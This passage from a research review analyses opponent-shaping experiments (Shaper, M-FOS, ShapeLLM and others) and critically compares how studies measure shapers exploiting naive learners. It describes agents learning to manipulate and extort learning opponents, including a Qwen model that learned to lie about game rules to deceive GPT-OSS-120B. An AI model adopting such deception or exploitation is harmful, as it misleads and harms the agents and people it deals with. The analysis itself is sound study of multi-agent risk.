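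Khan and colleagues concluded that the Coin Game is unsuitable for testing whether an agent can shape through long sequences of actions. A high score there is therefore no evidence that a shaper has used its memory or tracked the learner's progress over the trial, although the learner's losses are still real.

### Which coins Shaper takes during a trial

Khan and colleagues classified each moment of play by the colour of the last coin each player had taken. When neither player had taken a coin, Shaper took its own colour only 15% of the time. This rose to 25% if the learner had taken a coin of its own colour. Khan and colleagues interpret the lower rate as Shaper testing whether the learner will tolerate defection, and the increase as a response to the learner's cooperation.

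In the early episodes of the trial, the players spent 18% of their time in the state where Shaper had opened with its own colour and the learner had yet to take a coin, compared with 15% in the state where Shaper had opened with the learner's colour and the learner had yet to take a coin. Khan and colleagues think this suggests that Shaper was encouraging the learner to prefer its own colour. Later, the players spent more and more time in the state where Shaper had last taken the learner's coin and the learner had last taken its own. Even then, Shaper went for its own colour next about 25% of the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that without this occasional reward the learner would probably have turned to defection.

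This resembles what M-FOS did in the prisoner's dilemma, where it first encouraged cooperation and then exploited it. The evidence is weaker here, since the difference between 18% and 15% is small. Shaper's strong preference for the learner's coins is also puzzling. Any coin is worth 1 point to the player who takes it, so Shaper gains nothing directly by choosing the colour that hurts the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each defection saves the defector a point. The preference must either raise Shaper's score through its effect on the learner or be a habit that training never corrected.

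### The prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix

Khan and colleagues also tested the shapers in a harder grid world, "IPD in the Matrix", a smaller version of a game from the Melting Pot test suite. The grid is eight squares by eight, and each player sees only the part in front of it. The board has Cooperate coins and Defect coins, which either player can take. A player holding one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with probability 25%.

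Once both players hold at least one coin, either can fire a beam at the other. A hit makes them play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with probabilities set by the coins they hold. Both players then freeze for five steps while each sees what the other was holding, and restart from new positions with the coins back on the board. An episode can contain many rounds, so a player's score depends on how many rounds the two play as well as how they play them.

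| First player | Its mean score | Learner's mean score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| Pre-trained naive agent | 6.33 | 6.96 |
| Second naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Shaper and its learner both scored about four times the no-shaper baseline, and their gains were nearly equal. The Good Shepherd and the version of M-FOS trained by evolution strategies gained less than their learners. In any single round of the dilemma, the player more likely to cooperate has the lower expected score, so these two shapers must have brought a larger proportion of Cooperate coins than their learners did. Training did not penalize them for gaining less, because a shaper's objective is its own total, and 15 or 16 points is almost three times what it would have earned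 in a pair of naive learners.

The learner kept its gains in longer trials. After 1,000 episodes, Shaper averaged 21.94 and the learner 22.40. However, Khan and colleagues give a median of 6.84 for the Good Shepherd's learner, which is far from its mean of 24.35 and would put the Good Shepherd ahead. The longer trials support the mean, with the Good Shepherd scoring 15.43 and its learner 25.43.

Shaper got these results partly by controlling which coins were available. In the first 20 episodes of a trial, it picked up almost every coin on the board, about 3.5 per round, favoring Defect coins. This left the learner mostly Cooperate coins to take, so it went into each meeting holding mostly Cooperate coins. The meeting earned it some reward, and its next update made it more likely to collect the same coins again. By the end of the trial, about 60% of the learner's coins and 40% of Shaper's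 were Cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for a pair of independent learners.

This method of shaping has no counterpart in the matrix games, where a shaper can make defection less rewarding but can't stop the learner from trying it. Here the shaper removes the option for a while, and the learner gets into the habit of cooperating before it has much experience of defecting. This works only because a meeting in which the learner cooperates brings a higher reward than no meeting. In the Coin Game, a practised agent's speed can stop a beginner from learning anything, but in this game Shaper used its speed to limit what the learner could practise, and both players ended up better off.

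The outcome in the Matrix was far less lopsided than in the Coin Game, even though the same algorithm was maximising the same kind of total. One reason may be that nobody in the Matrix scores until both players hold coins and meet, so a shaper that kept the learner from getting coins would also keep itself from scoring. In the Coin Game, a shaper can collect points even if the learner never moves.

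### Matching pennies in the Matrix

Khan and colleagues built a version of matching pennies on the same grid, with coins that stand for heads and tails. Shaper averaged 0.14 per episode and the learner averaged −0.14. M-FOS trained by evolution strategies averaged 0.11, and the Good Shepherd averaged 0.00.

These gains are much smaller than the 0.9 per round that Shaper won in ordinary matching pennies. To exploit the learner here, the shaper has to work out which option the learner favors, find the right coins and then catch it with the beam. When two naive learners played each other, the player in the shaper's position averaged −0.10, so Shaper improved on that baseline by about 0.24.

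Unlike the Coin Game, this game separates the shapers with memory from the one without. The Good Shepherd's score of 0.00 is consistent with the argument that a learner can neutralise any fixed policy in a zero-sum game. But a player can also guarantee itself 0 by never picking up a coin, since the beam has no effect on a player without one. A score of 0.00 with no variation between runs might therefore mean that the Good Shepherd had learned to avoid the coins.

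### Cleaning the river

Meulemans and colleagues studied a different dilemma, CleanUp-lite, in 2024. Two players share a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. A player earns 1 point for each apple it picks, but apples grow more slowly as dirt builds up in the river and stop growing once there are three patches of dirt. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so each player would prefer the other to do it. A player can also zap the other, which usually freezes it for five steps.

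The shaper trained with COALA-PG, a policy-gradient method that accounts for the learner updating from a whole batch of games at once. Meulemans and colleagues did not start the learners from scratch, because beginners would have learned too slowly. This choice also makes blocked learning a less likely explanation for the results.

The shaper got the learner to zap less and to do more of the cleaning than the shaper did. Less zapping left both players more time to pick apples, and the cleaner river produced more of them. The shaper earned more reward than agents trained with M-FOS and other methods, and its learners earned more than the learners that faced those agents, although they did a larger share of the cleaning. The study compares these learners with ones that faced other shapers, so it doesn't show whether they did better than they would have with another naive learner.

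## Language models as shapers and as naive learners

The shapers in the matrix games and grid worlds were small networks built for one game. A language model already has behavioral tendencies before the first round, and it receives the rules and the record of play as text. Garcia Segura and colleagues released ShapeLLM, which they describe as the first study of shaping with such models, in October 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Earlier shaping methods were hard to apply to language models. LOLA needs second derivatives, which take a great deal of computation for a large model. Shaper keeps its memory in the hidden state of a recurrent network, which transformers, the networks behind most language models, don't have. ShapeLLM keeps the memory in the prompt instead.

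### Running counts instead of a hidden state

Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Training adjusts only small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, and an extra output that predicts future reward. In each round, each player receives a prompt with the payoffs and an instruction to answer with one of two letters, such as C or D. A move is a single token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step. A player that produces any other token gets a penalty one point below the worst payoff in the game, and the round is left out of the record.

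The learner's prompt also contains the result of the previous round. Five games run in parallel, and after each 20-round episode the learner updates its weights with PPO, using its 100 moves from that episode. The shaper updates after five such episodes and aims to maximize its total reward over all of them. Its prompt contains the result of the previous round and a running count of each joint outcome since the trial began, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".

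The counts keep the prompt short, but they omit the order of events. Forty rounds of cooperation followed by forty of defection leave the same counts as eighty rounds of alternation, so the shaper can tell only roughly how the learner is changing. The shaper also never sees the learner's weights or choice probabilities.

The shaper was difficult to train because at every point in a trial it had to predict its remaining reward, which covered a hundred rounds at the start and a single round at the end. At first, errors in these predictions swamped the signal about which moves were good. Some shapers learned to produce illegal tokens, apparently because this made the reward easier to predict. Garcia Segura and colleagues dealt with this by giving prediction errors much less weight.

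### A score above the fixed-policy ceiling

After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round over five random seeds, or ten for the chicken baseline.

| Game | Payoffs | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | both cooperate 3, 3; both defect 1, 1; lone defector 4, lone cooperator 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
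| Matching pennies | winner 1, loser −1 | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | both swerve 2, 2; crash −5, −5; lone swerver 1, the other 3 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, where the earlier version gave the other 2. If the shaper cooperates in a share x of rounds and the learner in a share y, their payoffs are

shaper: 1 − x + 3y

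learner: 1 − y + 3x

The ceiling for a fixed policy follows as it did before. A learner that has found its best reply earns at least 1, because it could always defect. So 3x ≥ y, which means the shaper has to cooperate at least a third as often as the learner. Its own payoff is then at most

1 − y/3 + 3y = 1 + 8y/3 ≤ 11/3 ≈ 3.67

The shaper's 3.96 is almost 0.3 above that. The two scores imply that the learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. This extraction is about as severe as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the learner averaged −2.8 against Shaper.

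The shaper could not have produced this result with a fixed policy if the learner had found its best reply to that policy. It must have used one kind of play to teach the learner to cooperate and then switched to another.

### Three phases of training

The training curves show such a change. The models cooperated often at first. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally lowered it gradually until it was defecting almost all the time. These phases spanned the whole training run, in which one shaper and one learner trained together, whereas M-FOS cycled between teaching and exploitation within a single trial.

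The two-probability model suggests a reason for the plateau. With these payoffs, the learner's gradient favours cooperation only if the shaper's reciprocity gap exceeds 1/3. A shaper that switched from frequent cooperation to constant defection would push the learner towards defection, and the shaper's own payoff would then fall. In the baseline pairs, naive learners trained with the same settings reached mutual defection, so nothing about the model or its adapters forced the learner to stay cooperative.

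The last phase is harder to explain, because by then cooperation was reducing the learner's payoff. Sampling may be the reason. A policy-gradient learner discovers that defection earns more by occasionally defecting and getting a better result. Once it cooperates more than 99% of the time, most of its batches of 100 moves contain no defection, so it has nothing to compare cooperation with. The shaper could then withdraw its rewards without changing the learner's behavior much. The same flattening protected the shaper in the log-odds example, though Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test whether it occurred here.

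### A predictable opponent in matching pennies

A score of 0.99 in matching pennies means that the shaper guessed the learner's move correctly in about 199 rounds out of 200. The learner's prompt includes no history except the previous round, so its chance of playing heads can depend only on that round. The shaper could be right so often only if that chance was close to 0 or 1 in nearly every round, which means the learner had in effect stopped randomising.

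The shaper's wins were split evenly between heads and tails, so the learner hadn't just settled on the same side in every run. The learners' training may explain some of their weakness. Naive learners drifted into deterministic play even against each other, until Garcia Segura and colleagues lowered the learning rate for this game.

### Who gets the better equilibrium in chicken

The chicken result looks similar in the table, but the shaper had a more limited effect. Any pair that avoids a crash earns a total of 4 points per round, split 2 and 2 or 3 and 1. Pairs of naive learners already ended at 3 and 1 or at 1 and 3, equally often. With a shaper the total was 3.99, almost the same, so the shaper mainly determined which player got 3.

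The shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved early in training, which left the learner to swerve. The learner lost its even chance of getting the better outcome, but it did learn its best reply, unlike the learner in the prisoner's dilemma.

If the two equilibria were equally likely, all five runs would turn out favourably by chance about 3% of the time. But the odds depend on how the two models play at the start, and it took a separate control to rule out initial play as the explanation.

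### Different habits and different prompts

A language model's initial behavior can depend on details unrelated to the game, such as the names of the moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues used this to create a range of opponents. They measured the model's choice probabilities with all 325 pairs of capital letters as move names, then picked pairs that made the learner choose the first move (cooperating, heads or swerving, depending on the game) about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. With N for cooperate and Y for defect, for instance, the untrained model cooperated more often after mutual defection (77% of the time) than after mutual cooperation (38%).

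They also tried two other prompts. One showed the payoffs in a table, and the other listed the two moves in reverse order. In each cell below, the first number is the shaper's score and the second is the learner's. The last row is a control in which no player trained as a shaper.

| Variation | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner starts near 75% | 3.99, 0.01 | 0.96, −0.96 | 3.00, 1.00 |
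| Learner starts near 50% | 3.95, 0.04 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| Learner starts near 25% | 3.98, 0.07 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.95, 1.05 |
| Payoffs in a table | 3.50, 0.53 | 0.94, −0.94 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| Moves in reverse order | 3.99, 0.02 | 0.98, −0.98 | 2.77, 1.23 |
| Control: extra counts only | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.05, 0.05 | 2.60, 1.38 |

The shaper won in every variation. It reduced its own cooperation sooner and further against more cooperative learners. Garcia Segura and colleagues infer that a shaper must reward learners inclined to defect for longer before it can exploit them. In the dilemma, the learners that were most cooperative at the start ended with the lowest scores, but the differences between the scores (0.01, 0.04 and 0.07) are within the margins of error.

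The prompt with a payoff table gave the weakest result in the dilemma. The shaper scored 3.50, below the ceiling of 3.67, but the learner still fell well short of the 1 it could have secured. These scores imply that the shaper cooperated in about 14% of rounds and the learner in about 88%. Garcia Segura and colleagues think the shaper's starting policy caused the weaker result, because changing the learner's starting habits had made little difference.

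With the order of the moves reversed, both players initially chose the first move almost every time, and in some runs of the dilemma and chicken they kept doing so throughout. The experimenters added an entropy bonus, which rewards using both moves and fades during training. Even with the bonus, one of the five chicken runs ended with both players swerving, which lowered the average to 2.77.

These tests support the claim that ShapeLLM works from many starting points, but Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each variation and adjusted the training settings from case to case. The results therefore don't show how one trained shaper would perform against a learner it hadn't encountered in training.

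### The control with extra information

The shaper's prompt contains more information than the learner's, which alone might give it an advantage. To test this, two naive learners were trained against each other, and one also saw counts of the outcomes so far in the current episode. The extra counts made no difference in the dilemma or matching pennies.

In chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 and got the better equilibrium in 80% of runs, but it began with an advantage, so this may not be evidence of shaping. At the start of training, it already went straight while the other player swerved in 40% of rounds. Garcia Segura and colleagues then renamed the other player's moves N and M, which reversed the pattern. The better-informed player now swerved while the other went straight in 46% of the opening rounds, and it scored 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00 in every run.

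ShapeLLM scored 2.99 against the opponent under the same N and M labels. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the chicken results were not due to starting habits, because the shaper won from a position in which an ordinary learner with extra information always lost.

The control's counts reset after each episode, while the shaper's lasted the whole trial, and the two also trained for different goals. To separate the effects of these differences, an experimenter would have to give an ordinary learner counts that last the whole trial.

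### How far the result reaches

The October 2025 version of the paper tests only one model, which is very small by current standards. The players choose between two letters without reasoning first or talking to each other. Real language agents could make promises, threaten or lie before they act, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether this would make shaping easier or harder. All their games are two-by-two, including two cooperative ones in which ShapeLLM raised both players' scores.

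The learner also updates its weights after every 20 rounds, using only the games it has just played against one opponent. An assistant whose weights stay fixed after release doesn't learn this way. Garcia Segura and colleagues have in mind models that continue to train on their interactions with other agents. The experiment is a warning about such models, since the shaper needed no access to the learner or control over it.

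### Learning inside the prompt

A language model with frozen weights can still adapt during a conversation, because each new move depends on everything earlier in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. When an opponent switched strategy mid-game, the models responded within a few rounds. This raises the question of whether a shaper can exploit in-context learning as it exploits weight updates.

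Weis and colleagues tested this in February 2026, though with small recurrent networks rather than language models. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. They first trained an agent against random five-number policies. The agent wasn't told which policy it faced, but it learned to identify the policy from the opponent's moves early in a game and then switch to the best reply.

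Next they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by getting it to adapt towards cooperation and then keeping the larger share.

Weis and colleagues ran the experiment with two training methods, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) and A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In PPI, a network learns to predict the next moves and rewards, and the agent uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and choose its moves. The exploiting agent averaged about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. Each exploiter faced a frozen agent trained by its own method, so the A2C exploiter may have scored higher because its opponent was easier to exploit or because it found a better strategy. They note that the A2C exploiter's play looked irregular, which suggests a complicated strategy fitted to that one opponent.

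Both scores are less extreme than ShapeLLM's. By the same argument as before, the ceiling for a fixed policy in this game is 1.5, and both exploiters stayed under it. The PPI exploiter earned slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. One likely reason is that this kind of exploiter has to teach its opponent from scratch in every game, which uses up some of the 100 rounds.

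The exploiters' scores also limit how well their victims can have done. When one player averages 1.25, the other can average at most 0.5, and only by cooperating in every round. When one player averages 0.9, the other could average anything from −0.45 to 0.9. Learning agents trained only against each other end up at about 0, so "extortion" here could mean that the victim gains less than the exploiter or that it does worse than it would against another learner.

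### A wider meaning of naive

The frozen agent takes no gradient steps while it plays, so it falls outside the usual definition of a naive learner. But it trained only against opponents that kept one policy for the whole game, so the way it adapts assumes that the opponent's policy is fixed. It looks for the best reply to the policy its opponent seems to have, and doesn't account for an opponent that chooses moves to influence that search. It is therefore naive in the sense that matters for shaping, and an opponent can still shape it even though its weights are frozen.

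A learner that updates its weights carries the effects of shaping into its next game, possibly against someone else. A frozen agent starts every game in the same state, so no damage accumulates, but it also can't learn from being exploited. A strategy that works on it once should keep working, and should work equally well on any copy with the same weights.

The same agent can be both a naive learner and a shaper. Within a game, it naively adapts to its opponent, while across games, its weight updates reinforce behaviour that steers how others adapt. Weis and colleagues' learning agents did both, and two of their PPI exploiters moved towards cooperation when trained against each other.

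### Experiments with larger models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, worked with larger models and a richer game. They first confirmed that naive learning leads to greedy play at this scale too. Models with four to eight billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when they trained against themselves, even though they had cooperated more at the start in the prisoner's dilemma.

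In each round of their new game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. Two players who always claim all ten coins get five each and average 27.5 points. If they report their hands honestly and let the winner take all ten, they average 50.

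Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, sometimes by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B would accept this and claim less. In one example that Piche and colleagues examined, the large model reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether the other player might be deceiving it. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, the Qwen model also began to exploit its opponent after about 150 steps.

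In these experiments, the usual result is reversed: a naive learner beats a fixed model that fails to punish greedy play. The small model was learning the best reply to an opponent whose weights never changed, so it was not shaping weight updates. The results show that a larger model's size does not protect it when only its opponent is training.

A fixed opponent that reciprocates gave the opposite result. Piche and colleagues trained one with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that avoids LOLA's expensive derivatives. A policy-gradient method usually weights each move by its advantage, which is how much better the move turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment changes the weight on player 1's move in round t to

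A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · (γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. If player 1 has recently done better than expected, the bracket is positive and the update favours moves that also help player 2. If it has done worse, the update favours moves that hurt player 2. Training therefore pushes the agent towards reciprocity. It needs both players' rewards during training but not afterwards.

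A new naive learner trained against the frozen Advantage Alignment agent couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate. So a fixed reciprocating policy can steer a language model's learning, just as it can steer the learning of a policy defined by five numbers. The outcome was not lopsided, though this agent had not been trained to earn as much as possible from learners. It did earn more than partners that cooperated unconditionally, 44.9 points to 37.1. The method isn't fully reliable, since two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

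*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models in a game between a seeker and a hider, against increasingly sophisticated opponents. The most advanced opponent models how another agent learns. Against it, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. More reasoning effort didn't consistently improve scores either. Because the runs with different model sizes also differed in prompts and computing budgets, they don't establish that larger models are worse at this, but they provide no evidence that scale alone makes a model hard to outplay.

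## How the studies measure the gap between shaper and learner

LOLA's −1.28, M-FOS's −0.51, Shaper's −0.1 and ShapeLLM's 3.96 are all scores against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, but the experiments differ in the learner's algorithm, the length of the trial, the payoffs and the stage at which the experimenters took the score. Some of these differences can change the outcome from extraction to unequal gain, or the reverse, even if the shaper is equally good at shaping.

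### Five protocols

The table gives the settings for the prisoner's dilemma.

| | LOLA | Good Shepherd | M-FOS | Shaper | ShapeLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs | exact | exact | exact | sampled | sampled |
| Learner's algorithm | gradient ascent | gradient ascent | gradient ascent | PPO | PPO |
| Learner's step size | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learner updates per trial | not stated | 50 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
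| New learner for each trial | yes (one trial per run) | yes | yes | yes | no reset described |
| Score | discounted return, stage not stated | shaper's return after each update | trial average | "converged" reward | average of 100 games after training |
| Number of runs | not stated | 5 | 10 | 20 learners | 5 |

The studies' step sizes are on different scales. With exact gradients, a step size of 1 has a much larger effect if the score is a discounted total than if it is an average per round. Khan and colleagues' learner takes eight gradient steps per update with the Adam optimiser. At a learning rate of 1, those steps could raise a probability from 50% to over 99.9%, though PPO's limit on policy changes should usually stop the increase sooner. ShapeLLM's learning rate applies to adapter weights inside a language model.

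Sampling makes learning noisier. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time with exact gradients and 66% with sampled ones. They report scores for LOLA against a naive learner only with exact gradients, so its small lead there was measured without sampling noise.

The shapers also start with different amounts of practice. A LOLA agent begins with a random policy and learns during the scored trial. Shaper finishes training before its scored trial, so its score excludes the period when it was still learning. Part of the difference between −1.28 and −0.1 may therefore come from practice.

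Scores averaged over a trial can suggest extraction when final scores would not. In the two-probability model, a learner that starts by cooperating half the time against a player who always defects, and lowers that probability by 0.05 per update, stops cooperating after ten updates. From then on, both players get −2. Averaged over the first 20 episodes, the learner scores −2.14 and the defector −1.73. Over 100 episodes, the learner's average is −2.03.

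M-FOS's result is too large to come only from the learner's initial cooperation. Lu and colleagues' learner averaged −2.14 over 100 episodes, so its total was 14 points lower than if it had averaged −2. A learner can fall at most 1 point below −2 in any episode, so M-FOS must have held it below −2 in at least 14 of them. Two naive learners in the same experiment averaged −1.98. If that is also an average over the whole trial, they must have reached mutual defection within a few episodes, which leaves little early cooperation to exploit.

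Khan and colleagues report "converged" reward, which suggests that the opening episodes contribute little or nothing to the figure. Shaper's −0.1 and M-FOS's −0.51 may therefore describe different parts of a trial.

The studies also count runs differently. Khan and colleagues' 20 runs are 20 different learners, so the small spread in Shaper's scores shows that it did similarly well against all of them, but not how much separately trained shapers would differ. ShapeLLM's five runs are five separately trained pairs.

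In matching pennies, chance can produce a sizeable gap between identical learners. Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of naive learners, whose final scores averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.37. M-FOS averaged 0.20 over ten runs. That would be hard to distinguish from chance if each run were a single pair, but each used a batch of 4,096 games, which makes the result more convincing.

### The better of two optimisers

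Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in the matrix games with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which tries 2,048 altered networks in each generation and keeps the best. They report whichever version did better against each opponent in their main results, and both versions in an appendix. Each cell below shows M-FOS's score and then its opponent's.

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm | Version in the main results |
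| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 | PPO |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 | Genetic algorithm |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 | Genetic algorithm |

Whether the naive learner ends up worse or better off with a shaper depends on the choice of optimiser. With PPO, the learner finished below the no-shaper baseline of −1.98, which is extraction, but with the genetic algorithm it finished 0.29 above the baseline, which is unequal gain.

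The pattern reverses against LOLA. The PPO version reached nearly equal cooperation, with LOLA ahead by 0.01, while the genetic algorithm version pushed LOLA's score below −2.

Lu and colleagues point out that M-FOS held both naive learners and LOLA below the mutual-defection payoff. This is true only of the combined results, because neither optimiser did it to both opponents. They also state that M-FOS beat the mutual-cooperation score of −1 against every other method. That too depends on which optimiser's results are used, since the PPO version scored −1.03 against LOLA.

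Choosing the better result is reasonable for testing whether a shaper can extract payoff from a naive learner at all, but it is a poor measure of how often extraction happens, and it favours lucky runs. If two optimisers were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, the better score would on average be about 0.56 standard deviations too high. Lu and colleagues don't give the spread across their ten runs, so it is unknown how much of the gap between −0.51 and −0.745 is due to chance.

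In the other two games, the conclusion about the naive learner is the same with either optimiser. M-FOS won 0.20 or 0.13 per round in matching pennies, depending on the optimiser, and 0.97 with both in chicken.

### From scores to outcomes

A pair of scores in the prisoner's dilemma can be converted into cooperation rates. Let S and L be the shaper's and learner's scores after adding 2 to each. If the shaper cooperates in a share x of rounds and the learner in a share y, then

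x = (S + 2L)/3

y = (2S + L)/3

M-FOS scores −0.51 and the learner scores −2.14, so S is 1.49 and L is −0.14. The shaper therefore cooperated in 40% of rounds and the learner in 95%. When scores are discounted, these percentages give earlier rounds more weight.

The cooperation rates don't show how often both players cooperated in the same round. If M-FOS never cooperated while the learner defected, both cooperated in 40% of rounds, only the learner cooperated in 54%, and both defected in 5%. The learner defected in only about 5% of rounds, so it can't have exploited M-FOS more often than that. M-FOS therefore exploited the learner in between 54% and 60% of rounds.

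The next table uses the same assumption for each pair, and its last column shows how far that assumption could be wrong. ShapeLLM's payoffs need a different conversion. Subtracting 1 from each score gives S and L, and then x = (S + 3L)/8 and y = (3S + L)/8.

| Shaper | Both cooperate | Only the learner cooperates | Both defect | Largest possible share in which only the shaper cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
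| LOLA | 55% | 9% | 37% | 37% |
| Good Shepherd, Khan and colleagues' retest | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | 62% | 32% | 6% | 6% |
| M-FOS, PPO | 40% | 54% | 5% | 5% |
| Shaper | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| ShapeLLM | 3% | 97% | under 1% | under 1% |

In the two M-FOS rows, the shaper's own cooperation rate separated extraction from unequal gain. Both versions got the learner to cooperate in about 94% of rounds, but the version trained by the genetic algorithm itself cooperated in 62% of rounds and the PPO version in only 40%.

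LOLA's scores give much less information about its play. They are consistent with LOLA exploiting the learner in 9% of rounds and never being exploited, but also with LOLA exploiting the learner in 45% of rounds and being exploited in 37%.

Balaguer and colleagues plot only the shaper's score, which may not show how large the gap is. If a shaper averages −0.75, the learner could average −1.5, with the shaper cooperating in 75% of rounds, or as little as −2.6, with the shaper never cooperating. The learner cannot score at the low end of this range once it has found its best reply to a fixed policy, but the plotted curves include the period when it is still learning.

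Raw scores from different payoff tables are not comparable. ShapeLLM's shaper finished 3.86 points ahead of its learner in a game where the largest possible gap is 4, and Shaper finished 2.7 ahead in a game where it is 3. Dividing each gap by its maximum gives 97% for ShapeLLM and 90% for Shaper. In any symmetric game with two moves, this ratio is the share of rounds in which the shaper exploited the learner minus the share in which the learner exploited the shaper.

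The same play can leave a learner worse off under one set of payoffs and better off under another. If M-FOS and its learner had cooperated at the same rates in Garcia Segura and colleagues' game, where cooperating gives the other player 3 instead of 2, the learner would have scored 1.26, above the baseline of 1.00, and the result would count as unequal gain rather than extraction. Judging whether a learner was worse off therefore requires a baseline with the same payoffs as well as the outcome frequencies.

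A misprint in Khan and colleagues' paper is another reason to report frequencies. Their payoff table gives 0 to a lone cooperator and −3 to a lone defector, which would make cooperation always the better move. Two naive learners scored −2.0 each, so the experiment must have used the usual payoffs. A reader relying on the printed table would conclude that Shaper cooperated alone in 90% of rounds, but the paper's plots of the joint outcomes show that it defected alone.

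### New learners and familiar partners

Khan and colleagues test the trained Shaper on newly initialised learners that keep updating throughout the trial. The scores therefore show that Shaper can lead an unfamiliar, untrained learner to cooperate and then exploit it.

In ShapeLLM's final test, by contrast, the shaper probably faces a learner that kept its weights from one trial to the next throughout training. Garcia Segura and colleagues initialise both players at the beginning of training and describe no reset between trials. Their training curves also suggest that the learner was not reset, because its behaviour changed gradually over 200 to 300 epochs, while a trial contains only five learner updates. They mention no updates during the 100 test games, so the weights were probably frozen then.

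A test with frozen weights can't measure shaping, because the learner is no longer learning. By the time the weights were frozen, the learner almost always cooperated, so a program that always defected would probably have scored at least as well as the shaper. The evidence for shaping comes from the training curves and the comparison with the baseline pairs.

The final test also doesn't show whether the learner would have kept cooperating at a loss. Games of 50 and 100 rounds gave almost the same scores as games of 20, but the learner had stopped updating, so it couldn't change its policy however long the game lasted. An experimenter would have to let it continue training to find out.

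ShapeLLM's trained shaper might also fail against a new learner. Unless its running counts made it behave differently with a new learner, it would defect from the start, and the learner would probably come to defect too. Shaper has succeeded against new learners in the prisoner's dilemma.

Joint training resembles a realistic situation in which two deployed systems that learn from each other could meet only once, with nobody resetting either of them. One successful exploitation would then be enough to do harm. But ShapeLLM's results support a narrower claim than Shaper's because they show only what happened to particular pairs during training.

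### Tuning and learning rates

Experimenters choose the learner's settings as well as the shaper's. Khan and colleagues tried four learning rates and three discount factors for the learner. For the prisoner's dilemma, they chose a learning rate of 1, the highest they tried, and a discount factor of 0.96, the lowest. They say they report the best parameters, which probably means those that gave the shapers the best results.

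The learner's step size matters because large steps can overshoot. In the two-probability model, the learner averaged −2.2 with steps of 0.4. With steps of 0.04, it would have averaged −2.02 if the shaper had alternated between tit-for-tat and defection in the same way. Shaper's learner might also have done much better than −2.8 with a lower learning rate.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the shaper separately for each game and often for each opponent. They varied its clipping range, which limits how far PPO moves a policy in one update, from 0.2 to 0.0001 across the three prisoner's dilemma opponents with different starting habits. They reduced the learning rate and clipping range because results varied widely between random seeds under the default settings. The small margins of error in their results therefore apply to tuned shapers, and an untuned one could be much less reliable.

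The shaper and learner also had different learning rates. In the main prisoner's dilemma and chicken experiments, the shaper's rate was a tenth of the learner's. In matching pennies, where Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the learner's rate tenfold, the shaper's rate was 2.4 times the learner's, and 45 times in the version with the moves in reverse order. (The shaper updates only once for every five learner updates, which offsets part of this difference.)

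Unequal learning rates could give one player an advantage without any shaping objective. In matching pennies, a player that adapts quickly can exploit a slower opponent's bias before the opponent corrects it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that changes very slowly is almost a fixed policy to the learner. If the slow player starts out reciprocating, the learner may become cooperative before the slow player stops rewarding cooperation.

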